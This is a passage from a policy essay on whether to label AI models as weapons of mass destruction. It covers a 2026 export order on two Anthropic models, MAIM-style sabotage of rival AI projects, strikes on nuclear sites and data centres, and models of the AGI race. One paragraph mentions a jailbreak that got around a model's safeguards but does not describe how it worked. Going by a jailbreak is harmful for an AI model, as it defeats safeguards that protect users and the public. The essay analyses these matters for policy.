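A label might also commit a president to more than he wants. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Secretary of State James Baker deliberately led Iraq to believe that a chemical attack might bring nuclear retaliation, although President Bush had privately decided against it. Iraq did not use its chemical weapons, possibly because of the threat. The political scientist Scott Sagan later called such threats a "commitment trap", because making one gives a president a stronger reason to carry it out if deterrence fails. The trap would be worse for AI-enabled hacking, which is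 much more common than chemical attack.

### First strikes

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers read this literally. Others also allow a state to act against an imminent attack, and usually cite the American secretary of state Daniel Webster. In 1837 British forces crossed into the United States and destroyed the steamer *Caroline*, which was supplying Canadian rebels. Webster demanded that Britain show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

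Neither reading depends on what a government calls the weapon. Jacobson (2025), a reporter at the fact-checking site PolitiFact, asked Anthony Clark Arend, a professor of international law, about the fentanyl order. Arend said that it had "absolutely no meaning" under international law, because selling drugs is not an armed attack. A rival's training run is not an armed attack either, regardless of what Washington calls the model.

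The label could still help a government stretch the idea of imminence. In its 2002 National Security Strategy, the Bush administration wanted to "adapt the concept of imminent threat" because rogue states and terrorists could hide WMD and use them without warning. In 2012, Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed a more careful test, in which a state would weigh the probability and scale of an attack and whether there would be another chance to prevent it. Since scale counts, a government could use a WMD label to argue for acting earlier. Earlier, in 2004, a UN panel rejected unilateral action against threats that were not yet imminent, and recommended that a state with good evidence of such a threat take the matter to the Security Council.

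The invasion of Iraq shows that a weapons label can lead to war. Secretary of State Colin Powell presented intelligence on Iraqi WMD to the Security Council in February 2003, and the invasion began in March. The United States and Britain based their legal case mainly on Iraq's breaches of earlier Council resolutions, which they said revived the Council's 1990 authorisation of force. Britain's attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, had advised that there was no right of preventive self-defence in international law. In 2004 American investigators reported that Iraq had no WMD stockpiles and had destroyed its chemical weapons in 1991.

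The label "weapons of mass destruction" helped win support for the Iraq war. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, said afterwards that WMD was the one reason for war everyone in the government could agree on. In a 2004 report for the Carnegie Endowment, Joseph Cirincione, Jessica Mathews and George Perkovich argued that treating nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as a single threat distorted the assessment of the war's costs and benefits. Iraq had used poison gas in the 1980s, so suspicions about gas were reasonable. Because the label also covered nuclear weapons, those suspicions made a nuclear threat seem more plausible than the evidence justified.

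An AI label would invite the same mistake. In public debate, evidence that a foreign company's model was good at finding software flaws could become evidence of a WMD programme. The accused state would struggle to clear itself. Iraq could not do so even while inspectors were searching hundreds of sites, and a model is much easier to hide than a chemical plant. That difficulty would also make the label convenient for a government that wanted to carry out MAIM's threats of sabotage. But the label may not have caused the Iraq war, because several senior officials had wanted to remove Saddam Hussein for years.

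### Restraint

In April 2004 the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which binds every UN member, including those outside the weapons treaties. States must not help non-state groups to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must also outlaw attempts by such groups to obtain these weapons, secure related materials and control exports.

A national WMD label would not bring hacking models under the resolution, which covers only those three kinds of weapon. The resolution might already cover a model that helps with biology, because the "related materials" it covers include technology on a national control list that could be used to design or produce such a weapon. A state could therefore put the model on its ordinary dual-use list and argue that the resolution applied, without calling the model a WMD.

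Creating a taboo against a weapon is harder than adding it to a list. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argued that moral revulsion helped stop American leaders from using nuclear weapons, even against enemies who could not retaliate in kind. Sagan and Benjamin Valentino found less revulsion among the public. In a survey they published in 2017, a majority of Americans approved of a hypothetical nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians to spare American troops.

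The taboo on chemical weapons is older than the WMD class, since states banned the use of gas in war in 1925. It affected how the United States responded to Syria's civil war. By mid-2013 about 100,000 people had died in the war, most of them killed with conventional weapons, and the United States had not attacked the government. After a sarin attack killed hundreds near Damascus that August, President Obama threatened air strikes. Syria then joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and surrendered about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. But it evidently kept some, and when it used sarin again in 2017, the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at one of its air bases.

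The special status of chemical weapons therefore led to both large-scale disarmament and a limited attack. Syria could join a treaty and hand its weapons over to inspectors. A state accused of having a WMD-class AI model would have no such treaty or inspectors, so it would find it harder to escape punishment by complying.

### The fentanyl order

On 15 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14367, *Designating Fentanyl as a Weapon of Mass Destruction* (Federal Register, 2025), which designates illicit fentanyl and its core precursor chemicals as WMD and describes the drug as "closer to a chemical weapon than a narcotic". The designation covers fentanyl made, sold or held for sale in violation of drug law, so fentanyl used in hospitals is still a medicine. A president could similarly write an AI order that covers a model only when someone holds it without a licence.

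The order told agencies to pursue more prosecutions and heavier sentences, go after traffickers' assets and banks, and trace smuggling networks with intelligence methods developed for WMD. The military had to add fentanyl to its plans for chemical incidents. The defence secretary and attorney general had to decide whether the threat warranted military help for law enforcement.

None of this amended the criminal statute on WMD, and Jacobson reports that its definition would have to be expanded to include fentanyl as a street drug. Mark Cancian, a defence analyst, told him that Congress had terrorists in mind when it passed the law. But Cancian thought the administration might stretch a related law on military help in WMD emergencies to justify sending troops into cities.

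The specialists also disagreed about labelling fentanyl a weapon of mass destruction. Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution found the label plausible because synthetic opioids killed about 42,000 people in the year to April 2025. Brendan Green, a political scientist, called it "not even close to reasonable", given how people had used the term in the past. Users die one at a time, usually after a sale, whereas a weapon of mass destruction can kill a crowd. The label fits weaponised fentanyl better. In 2002 Russian forces pumped a gas that was probably related to fentanyl into a Moscow theatre that Chechen militants had seized, and more than 100 people died.

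Human Rights Watch's *Trump Labels Fentanyl ‘Weapon of Mass Destruction’* (2025) warned that the order could enable abusive military action. The United States had already carried out about two dozen strikes on boats that it accused of carrying drugs, so the label cannot have caused those strikes. Beck (2025), in *Executive Order Designates Fentanyl as Weapon of Mass Destruction*, noted that the order came amid controversy over them. Green thought the label could provide a "political hook" for more strikes but "hardly seems necessary", since presidents already claimed very broad powers to use force. Reason's *Calling cartels ‘narcoterrorists’ turns drug enforcement into war making* (2026) blames a different label, "narcoterrorists", for the same move toward war, which suggests that governments could use other labels to the same end.

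The order labeling fentanyl a weapon is a good test of what such a label does inside the government that applies it. The label changed priorities and rhetoric much more than law. But drug cartels are not rival states with arsenals, so the order is poor evidence of how China would respond to AI being labeled a weapon.

### The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

No American government has formally labelled an AI model a WMD. The nearest case is the Commerce Department's June 2026 order, which briefly cut off foreigners worldwide from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. National Law Review explains that both are the same underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against uses such as hacking, and gave a smaller group access to Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted.

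In a letter that Anthropic received at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (NewsTimes, 2026) reports that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Dawn) reports that he threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". The order also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company couldn't screen its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

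The danger remains disputed. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials appeared to be worried about a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company said it had seen the technique find only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) attributes the government's concern to warnings from Amazon executives and National Security Agency reviewers. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem.

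Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, identifies the policy choice behind this dispute. A government can control only those models that give adversaries something they could not get elsewhere, or it can control any model with a sensitive capability. Anthropic's defence relied on the first approach, because similar models were already available. The second is easier to administer and lets a government act before a capability spreads, but it could cover nearly every advanced model. Hoefer considers both approaches defensible but objects that officials were choosing between them case by case, without a published standard. This criticism is fair and would apply equally to a WMD label.

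According to Mondaq, Lutnick cited two legal grounds for the order. One was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets the department require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Harvard Law Review calls the second ground odd because the order applied to foreigners from every country.

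Neither ground mentions WMD, although the department could have used one that does. Just Security, writing before the letter's text became public, noted that the same Act lets officials require a licence, by private letter, for any activity that may involve developing WMD. They have used that power fairly regularly for chip exports to China. Lutnick's order led to a worldwide shutdown without any claim that the models could help somebody make a WMD. Anyone who wants a WMD label because they think ordinary law is too weak has to explain what the label would add to the powers officials already have.

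The department began to relent on 26 June. In a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The list included operators of critical infrastructure, and the exemption covered foreign employees of both the listed organisations and Anthropic. Fable 5 stayed offline, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first. This makes sense under dual-use law, where officials judge the user as well as the item.

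On 30 June Lutnick lifted the requirement for both models, and access to Fable 5 began to return the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026). The department reserved the right to reimpose the controls. The episode lasted 18 days.

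### Whether remote access is an export

Legion LegalTech, which used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. It asked a federal court in Washington to throw out the order, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers. The company dropped the case after access returned, so the court never ruled on the order. One of its lawyers, in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, said the real issue was whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

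The main legal question was whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. Anthropic keeps the weights on computers it controls, so a customer in Toronto receives answers but no software. In his letter, Lutnick treated this access as a "release" of controlled technology. The department had taken the opposite view in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. DeButts, a lawyer writing about the 2014 opinion, explained that a company doesn't export software to a foreign customer by letting the customer use it in the cloud. Congress was also considering a Remote Access Security Act to give the department power over remote access. The act would have been largely unnecessary if the department already had that power.

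The department's position makes more sense as policy than as a reading of existing law. A foreign hacker who can get working attack code from a model gains much of the benefit of owning the model, at least until the company cuts him off. Members of Congress asked on 18 June for a fuller legal explanation and for details of how officials had evaluated the models (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

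### The November 2026 rule

In November the Commerce Department extended its controls to another kind of remote access, in which Chinese companies rent advanced chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that Congress had still not passed the Remote Access Security Act. The department also maintained that existing rules had prohibited such arrangements since 2023, a claim that National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) treats with some mockery. The November rule has a firmer legal basis than the June letter in one respect, because it requires a licence for supplying or repurposing physical chips, which are plainly exportable items.

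The rule also deleted the control list's entry for model weights, 4E091, Morrison Foerster reports. Officials can still restrict a model by letter, as they did in June, but a developer may not know that its model is too dangerous to export until the letter arrives. As a better method, Mondaq suggests that the department publish the technical features that concern it in a temporary category on its control list.

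The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) justifies the chip controls partly by warning that AI could help develop "more effective weapons of mass destruction", a justification that does not require calling AI itself a WMD.

### One model under three labels

Suppose an American company trains a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in power station software. The WMD column in the table assumes that Congress passes a law treating the model like a biological weapon, because a presidential order alone could not create the crimes in such a law.

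| Situation | WMD | Dual-use item | Ordinary software |
|---|---|---|---|
| A German grid operator wants to search its own systems for flaws | It needs an exception to a general ban | It may need a licence, which officials would probably grant | It opens an account |
| An Indian engineer joins the company's American office | She needs government clearance to work on the model | The company may need a licence before giving her access | She starts work |
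| The company publishes the weights | It commits a serious crime | It is probably free to do so, because export law generally exempts published software | It is free to do so |
| A criminal uses the model to shut down a hospital, and a patient dies | He faces life imprisonment or death | He faces up to life under computer crime law if he was at least reckless about causing death | He faces the same penalty |
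| China trains an equally capable model | Washington can accuse China of having a WMD programme | Washington tightens chip controls | American companies compete for customers |

The label adds little to the criminal's punishment. It affects the German operator much more, who loses a defensive tool or waits a long time for it. A WMD law would help most with publication, because dual-use law is weak there. But Congress could prohibit the publication of certain model weights without calling them a WMD, which would avoid giving anyone a new argument for attacking China.

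### Evidence that would favour a label

To justify a WMD label for AI, supporters would have to show that the label prevents more harm than it causes. If a preventive war did ten times as much harm as an AI-enabled attack, a label that caused one extra war would have to prevent more than ten attacks to be worthwhile.

A state's refusal to use a labelled capability would be good evidence of restraint if using it would have helped and retaliation was unlikely. Researchers could also compare how often states used two capabilities that were about equally useful when only one carried the label. Records of private deliberations would help show why a state held back, because a state that rejected an AI-enabled attack on a power grid might have doubted that the attack would work. Tannenwald used such records to argue that the nuclear taboo had influenced American presidents.

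The timing of threats would help show whether the label provokes them. If a government began threatening foreign laboratories only after it adopted the label, and left alone equally dangerous laboratories outside the class, the label would be a likely cause. If the threats came first, as the boat strikes came before the fentanyl label, the label would look more like an excuse. Rival governments adopting the same prohibition for their own companies without pressure from Washington would be an early sign in the label's favour. If they instead hid their work and demanded the same weapon, the label would probably be doing more harm than good.

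## Can a rival AI project be observed and stopped?

A government that threatens to sabotage a rival's AI project has to know what the project can do and be able to delay it long enough to matter. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which states could escalate from espionage to physical attack, depends on both. A state might identify a dangerous project but be able to delay it by only a few weeks, or it might be very good at sabotage but attack the wrong data centre.

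### What an outsider can see

The largest data centres are easy to find because they cover a lot of land and use as much power as a city. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold accepts this in AI Frontiers, but argues that chips, computing power and data centres are an unreliable guide to how close a country is to superintelligence. Progress also comes from better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data, and satellites cannot photograph these.

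Arnold expects American analysts to make two kinds of mistake. They might raise the alarm when they see China stockpiling advanced chips, though China is only preparing a national cloud service, or they might miss a new model design and respond too late. His main example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that surprised senior American officials in January 2025 because it was so good for its cost. The example is weaker than it looks because DeepSeek had released a preview of R1 two months earlier and had described its previous model in a public paper. Officials could have seen much of this coming if they had been watching, although a secret project would be harder to follow.

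Outsiders also can't easily see how a company uses a model before releasing it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so anyone who judged the company by its products was seven months out of date. This gap matters most for intelligence recursion, because a company could automate all its AI research without releasing anything. From the outside, a data centre running thousands of automated researchers looks much like one answering customers' questions.

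Arnold adds that a breakthrough could come too quickly for spies to report it, and that at least a dozen American laboratories are working on advanced AI, some at several sites. Governments may also spread false information about their progress. Espionage could provoke a rival, because the secrets that reveal a project's progress would also help the spy's country copy it.

False alarms could be common even if intelligence agencies were good at their job. Suppose 5 of 100 large foreign projects are dangerous, and analysts correctly classify 90% of the dangerous projects and 90% of the harmless ones. They would flag 4 or 5 dangerous projects and 9 or 10 harmless ones, so about two-thirds of their alarms would be false.

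A frightened government might act on such an alarm anyway. If it thinks ignoring a dangerous project would be ten times as bad as attacking a harmless one, it should attack whenever it puts the chance of danger above 1 in 11, or about 9%.

### Whether espionage can fill the gap

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They are right about the source of the fear, but MAIM also requires better intelligence than most alternatives. A state that relies on sabotage has to choose a target and a date, whereas a state that concentrates on protecting its own data centres and nuclear forces loses little if it misjudges a rival's progress by six months.

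Hendrycks and Khoja's second answer is that states would have time to react, because they expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence. David Abecassis, another critic of MAIM, suggested that it might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja add that states could agree on earlier warning signs if a recursion left too little time. Even a slow recursion leaves time to react only if a rival notices it soon after it starts. If a recursion takes nine months, and spies need six months to detect it and leaders need two more to agree on a response, saboteurs have one month left.

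Spies can detect progress that satellites miss. Someone who can read a company's internal messages may learn about a new algorithm before any data centre changes. Delaney thinks American companies probably won't be secure enough to stop China from following their technical progress. Arnold also considers security at Western laboratories very lax. He thinks American spies have a harder job in China, though Chinese companies' habit of publishing their models helps.

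Even with good access, however, Chinese leaders could dismiss an accurate report about an American project. Delaney notes that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the question of whether security at AI projects will stay weak enough for rival governments to see one another's progress. This access may not last as companies improve their defences. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that a state might start hiding its most advanced work, leading a rival to attack the wrong data centre.

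Nuclear history supports Arnold's caution. Before the 1991 Gulf War, American intelligence and international inspectors missed most of Iraq's secret uranium enrichment programme. In 2003 the United States wrongly believed that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. Even when inspectors could visit Iran's declared enrichment plants, governments disagreed about what Iran intended. In March 2025 the American director of national intelligence told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. Three months later Israel attacked, saying that Iran could have one within months.

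A state with good spies can probably tell which foreign companies are among the leaders in AI and roughly how much computing power they have. That would be good enough for export controls. The state is much less likely to know in which month one of these companies will reach a dangerous capability, so it would have a poor basis for timing an attack.

In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger comes from a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is to winning the race. She thinks a faster and more transparent race could be safer, but Miles Brundage argues in his chapter that speed makes companies neglect safety and security. Transparency would help on either view, but companies racing for a decisive advantage have strong reasons to avoid it.

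### What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) presents the best-known dataset on such attacks, covering cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. States were more likely to do either if they had fought the other country before, if it was highly autocratic, or if the two had very different foreign policy interests. The United States and China fought each other in Korea and disagree about a great deal, so the pattern offers little reassurance that they would not attack each other's AI projects.

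Yet nearly all the attacks that states carried out were on countries without nuclear weapons. An exception came in 1991, when Iraq, during a war, fired missiles towards Israel's Dimona reactor and missed. The Kennedy administration considered attacking China's nuclear sites in 1963 and asked whether Moscow would cooperate. Moscow wasn't interested, and China tested its first bomb the next year. In 1969, when China had the bomb, the Soviet Union considered attacking it but also held back. These two cases are closer than the others to a contest between today's AI powers.

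The dataset explains when states attack, but not how much time they gain. For that, the individual cases are more useful.

In 1981 Israel destroyed Iraq's French-built Osirak reactor before it began operating. Defenders of the raid say it closed Iraq's route to a plutonium bomb, and Iraq still had no bomb ten years later. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which uses Iraqi sources, reaches a more mixed conclusion. Before the raid, Iraq had been drifting towards a weapons option but had no proper weapons programme. Afterwards Saddam Hussein started a secret one based on uranium enrichment. This route was slower and more difficult, but by 1991 Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon. Khidir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who defected, later said the programme's staff had grown from 400 to 7,000, though other Iraqi scientists accused him of exaggerating.

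The raid therefore probably delayed the easier route and led Iraq to work much harder on another. It also made the programme harder to see, which is one reason foreign intelligence agencies missed so much of it. A state that bombed an AI project could likewise lose sight of the next one.

Stuxnet, malware that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant around 2009–2010. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American think tank, estimated that it destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, roughly a tenth of those installed. American officials told the New York Times that it had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (Barzashka, 2013) found the evidence of its effect inconclusive and argued that the attack might even have benefited Iran on balance. Iran's enrichment capacity kept growing,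 and its engineers learned about their vulnerabilities. Nobody knows how fast the programme would have grown without the attack, so it is hard to rule out either a two-year delay or almost none.

In June 2025, Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's main enrichment sites. President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" them. A leaked preliminary assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months, while a Pentagon spokesman soon after said one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months. His inspectors also lost track of about 440 kg of highly enriched uranium, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. The United States and Israel bombed Iran again eight months after the June strikes.

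These attacks probably delayed the programme, but none ended it by itself. Estimates of the delay differ several-fold, partly because the people who ordered an attack have a reason to exaggerate its success.

### The 2026 attacks on commercial data centres

Until 2026, nobody had much evidence about what a military attack would do to a large commercial data centre. On 1 March, a day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones directly hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and water from the firefighting caused further damage, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). According to Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026), it was not yet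 clear whether Iran had aimed at Amazon.

Later events made deliberate targeting much more likely. That spring, Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened several American technology companies by name. In July they claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main Bahrain hub with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026).

Amazon can usually move work from a damaged data centre to others nearby, so the disruption looked limited at first. But The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* found in September that the sites in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain were still mostly offline. More than 130 computing services remained disrupted at one site and 140 at the other, and Amazon had restored only five at each. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that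 some customers lost data permanently.

A few drones can evidently help put a data centre out of action for half a year, which supports Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that the AI industry is physically vulnerable. Amazon's guards, fences and cameras can keep out intruders but not missiles. AI data centres are easier targets than these cloud sites because they are usually much larger. The Journal cites an estimate that each gigawatt of capacity costs at least \$50 billion to build.

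The attacks are much weaker evidence that bombing would stop an AI project. Amazon told its customers to move to other regions, and many did. An AI company that lost a training site could also move its work if it had copied the model elsewhere and could find enough spare chips. Copying the model is easy, but finding the chips might take months, especially if the saboteur hit several sites.

The Journal reported that some companies were going ahead with new data centres in the region, but that OpenAI had not signed a lease for a huge planned complex in Abu Dhabi. Emirati officials have discussed putting data centres underground and installing drone defences nearby. Building underground would add to an already enormous cost, but a state that had already lost one data centre might pay it, much as Iraq hid its nuclear programme better after the attack on Osirak.

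Iran was already at war when it attacked these sites, and neither the Emirates nor Bahrain has nuclear weapons. A government considering an attack on data centres in Texas or Inner Mongolia would have much more reason to fear retaliation.

### How long a delay has to be

A saboteur that only wants to catch up needs to delay its rival by about as long as its own lag. If China is six months behind the United States, one six-month delay would bring them level, provided China's own work continued undisturbed. Preventing superintelligence altogether would require the saboteur to keep delaying the rival's project for years.

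Suppose that each attack costs a project $d$ months of work and that the saboteur can attack once every $m$ months. If $d$ is less than $m$, the project still moves forward at

$$1 - \frac{d}{m}$$

of its normal speed. A three-month delay every six months halves the speed, so a project with two years of work left would take four. If better security cuts each delay to one month, it would take about two years and five months. The saboteur also has to find a new weakness each time, which is why *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists the viability of repeated sabotage as an open question.

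*Against racing to AGI* reaches the same conclusion, that deterrence could slow AI development but is unlikely to halt it permanently. It also warns that better security could make covert sabotage impossible, leaving missiles as the only threat. MAIM would then lack the milder options that make it less dangerous than an ordinary threat of war.

A delay can still be valuable if governments use it to negotiate, and a year might be enough to agree on inspections. But if the two sides spend that year repairing, hiding and protecting their projects, they will gain little.

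### Why shared danger may not stop a race

If sabotage is unreliable, fear of a common disaster might still restrain both sides, as fear of nuclear war does. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this fear would not stop an AI race. He imagines two states competing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. In the simplest version of his model:

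- $V$ is the value of AGI to the state that deploys it first, while the other state gets nothing;
- $I$ is the cost of deploying it;
- $\pi$ is the chance that the AGI is safe;
- $D$ is the damage that each state suffers if it is not.

A state that deploys first can expect

$$\pi V - (1 - \pi)D - I$$

while a state that waits for its rival to deploy can expect

$$-(1 - \pi)D$$

The expected damage, $(1 - \pi)D$, is the same for both options because a disaster would hurt both states whoever caused it, so it cancels out when a state compares them. Deploying first is better whenever $V$ exceeds $I/\pi$, however large $D$ is.

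Tan contrasts this with a nuclear first strike. Here $\pi$ is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons before it can retaliate, $D$ is the damage from retaliation, $I$ is the cost of the strike and $V$ is the value of winning. A state that waits survives and can expect about 0, so striking is worthwhile only if $V$ exceeds

$$V^* = \frac{I + (1 - \pi)D}{\pi}$$

The table gives the value that the prize must exceed in each case, with an invented cost of $I = 5$.

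| Chance of success ($\pi$) | Nuclear strike, $D = 100$ | Nuclear strike, $D = 200$ | AGI deployment, any $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 17 | 28 | 5.6 |
| 0.1 | 950 | 1,850 | 50 |

A secure second-strike capability makes a first strike very unlikely to succeed, so a state would need an enormous prize to justify attacking. More destructive retaliation makes the required prize even larger. In the AGI race, a lower chance of success also increases the required prize, because the winner is less likely to collect it, but the size of the disaster doesn't affect how large the prize must be.

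Suppose the prize is worth 10, $\pi$ is 0.9 and $D$ is 100. Deploying first is worth $9 - 10 - 5 = -6$, so a state with no rival would not deploy. But if its rival is about to deploy, waiting is worth −10, so the state deploys. Both would have been better off if neither had deployed. Tan calls the range of prizes where this happens, from 5.6 to 17 in the example, the "suicide region". A worse potential disaster widens the range by raising its top and leaving its bottom unchanged.

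Fear of disaster can even make a state hurry. If a state thinks its own AGI has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's only 80%, deploying first appears to cut the risk of disaster from 20% to 10%. If that reduction is worth more than the cost of deployment, the state would deploy even if AGI were otherwise worth nothing to it. Both states will hurry if each believes its own AGI is safer.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the rival will deploy if the state waits. Suppose instead that the rival would deploy only with probability $\rho$, and that nothing happens otherwise. The threshold becomes

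$$\frac{I + (1 - \rho)(1 - \pi)D}{\pi}$$

The threshold equals Tan's AGI threshold when $\rho$ is 1 and his nuclear threshold when $\rho$ is 0. With $\pi = 0.9$ and an even chance that the rival holds back, it is about 11, so the size of the disaster matters again. The prospect of disaster restrains a state to the extent that it believes its rival might hold back too.

A model that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) built for RAND supports this reading. As Tan describes it, both sides can choose restraint before the race begins, and restraint is stable if the harm from unsafe AGI outweighs the advantage of being first. Tan's own model starts once the race is under way, when each side assumes that the other will continue. His pessimism is justified for two states that already expect no restraint from each other, but his model doesn't show that they had to reach that point.

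Better observation could help, because a state that knows its rival is years from success does not have to hurry. But Tan points out that it could also cause panic, since a state that learns its rival is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system. He therefore thinks monitoring should come with an agreement to share the benefits. If the loser were sure of half the benefits, neither state would gain anything by being first.

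Tan doesn't model an attack on the rival's project, but his payoffs suggest that shared danger could encourage one. If the rival is about to deploy, a successful attack avoids an expected loss of $(1 - \pi)D$, where $\pi$ is the probability that the rival's system is safe and $D$ is the loss from a disaster. With $D = 100$, that is 10 if $\pi$ is 90% and 90 if $\pi$ is 10%. This expected loss cancels out of the decision to race, but it favours attacking, especially against a rival that looks careless. A state would have to weigh this against the risk of war, and an attack that only delayed deployment would be worth less.

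### When a preventive attack is most likely

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine three scenarios in which a state might go to war over AGI. They conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. A revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both conclusions.

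MAIM's supporters expect the state that is behind to attack before the leader develops AGI. If Burdette and Demelash are right, the greater danger could come afterwards, when a leader with AGI sees a rival catching up. By then the leader might have much better weapons and less to fear from retaliation. The American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 is a partial counterexample, because President Truman refused calls from some Americans for a preventive war against the Soviet Union. This is weak evidence, since it is one case and the American arsenal was small at first. Burdette and Demelash's conclusions are informed judgments based on political reasoning about scenarios, not measured probabilities.

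A second RAND study, which an Argentine military engineering school summarises in *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, draws on the history of nuclear proliferation and other shifts in power. It finds that leaders who don't know what AGI can do may imagine the worst and attack, or may refuse to risk a war over a vague and possibly distant danger. The second reaction is a serious problem for MAIM, which depends on leaders acting before the danger is obvious.

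The newsletter Import AI describes a dilemma for anyone who advises governments. Explaining how powerful AI may become could help leaders prepare, but it could also persuade them that a rival's project is worth going to war over. Keeping them ignorant would be a poor solution, because they might then first learn about AGI during a crisis.

A leading state could also try to make its rivals less afraid. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) assumes that rivals would consider a preventive war if they thought the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage and would use it against them. Washington could try to persuade them that it wouldn't use the advantage that way, without giving up its lead. Making them somewhat more confident of this might be enough to keep them from attacking. But promises are easy to make, and because AGI might last a long time, a Chinese government that trusted one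 American president would still have to worry about the next.

### Tests of detection and delay

Governments could test how well they can observe AI projects without having to attack anyone. Using only the information available to a foreign intelligence service, analysts would estimate what a company's unreleased models could do and when a model crossed a set threshold. An independent judge would compare their estimates with the company's own test results. The test would have to include harmless projects so that the judge could count false alarms. An American agency could try this on American companies that agreed to take part. If the analysts usually gave several months' warning and most of their alarms were correct, Arnold's objection would be much weaker. If they found the big data centres but missed the date by half a year, he would be right about timing, which matters most for sabotage.

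An AI company could measure the delay by simulating the sudden loss of its main training site and timing how long it takes to resume work elsewhere. The test should also cover the loss of several sites at once and a second disruption after the company has improved its defences. MAIM's threats would carry little weight if recovery took a few weeks, but a great deal if it took a year. The Amazon sites will provide some evidence about how long physical repairs take, but not about how fast an AI company could move its work.

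No exercise can show how a government would react to a real attack. The best evidence would be internal records from states that have been attacked, like those Braut-Hegghammer used for Iraq. Iranian records from after June 2025 would be particularly useful. If they showed that Iran's leaders had become more determined to build a bomb, a few months of delay would not seem worth it. Supporters of MAIM would then need a good reason to expect American or Chinese leaders to react differently.

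## Can AI-enabled attacks be deterred without escalation?

An attack that delayed a rival's AI project by a few months would not be worth starting a war. Studies using records of real operations, surveys and war games have mostly found that states respond to cyberattacks with restraint. Nearly all of this evidence concerns limited operations that somebody planned and ordered. An AI-enabled attack might do much more damage or happen without anyone ordering it.

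### How states have responded to cyberattacks

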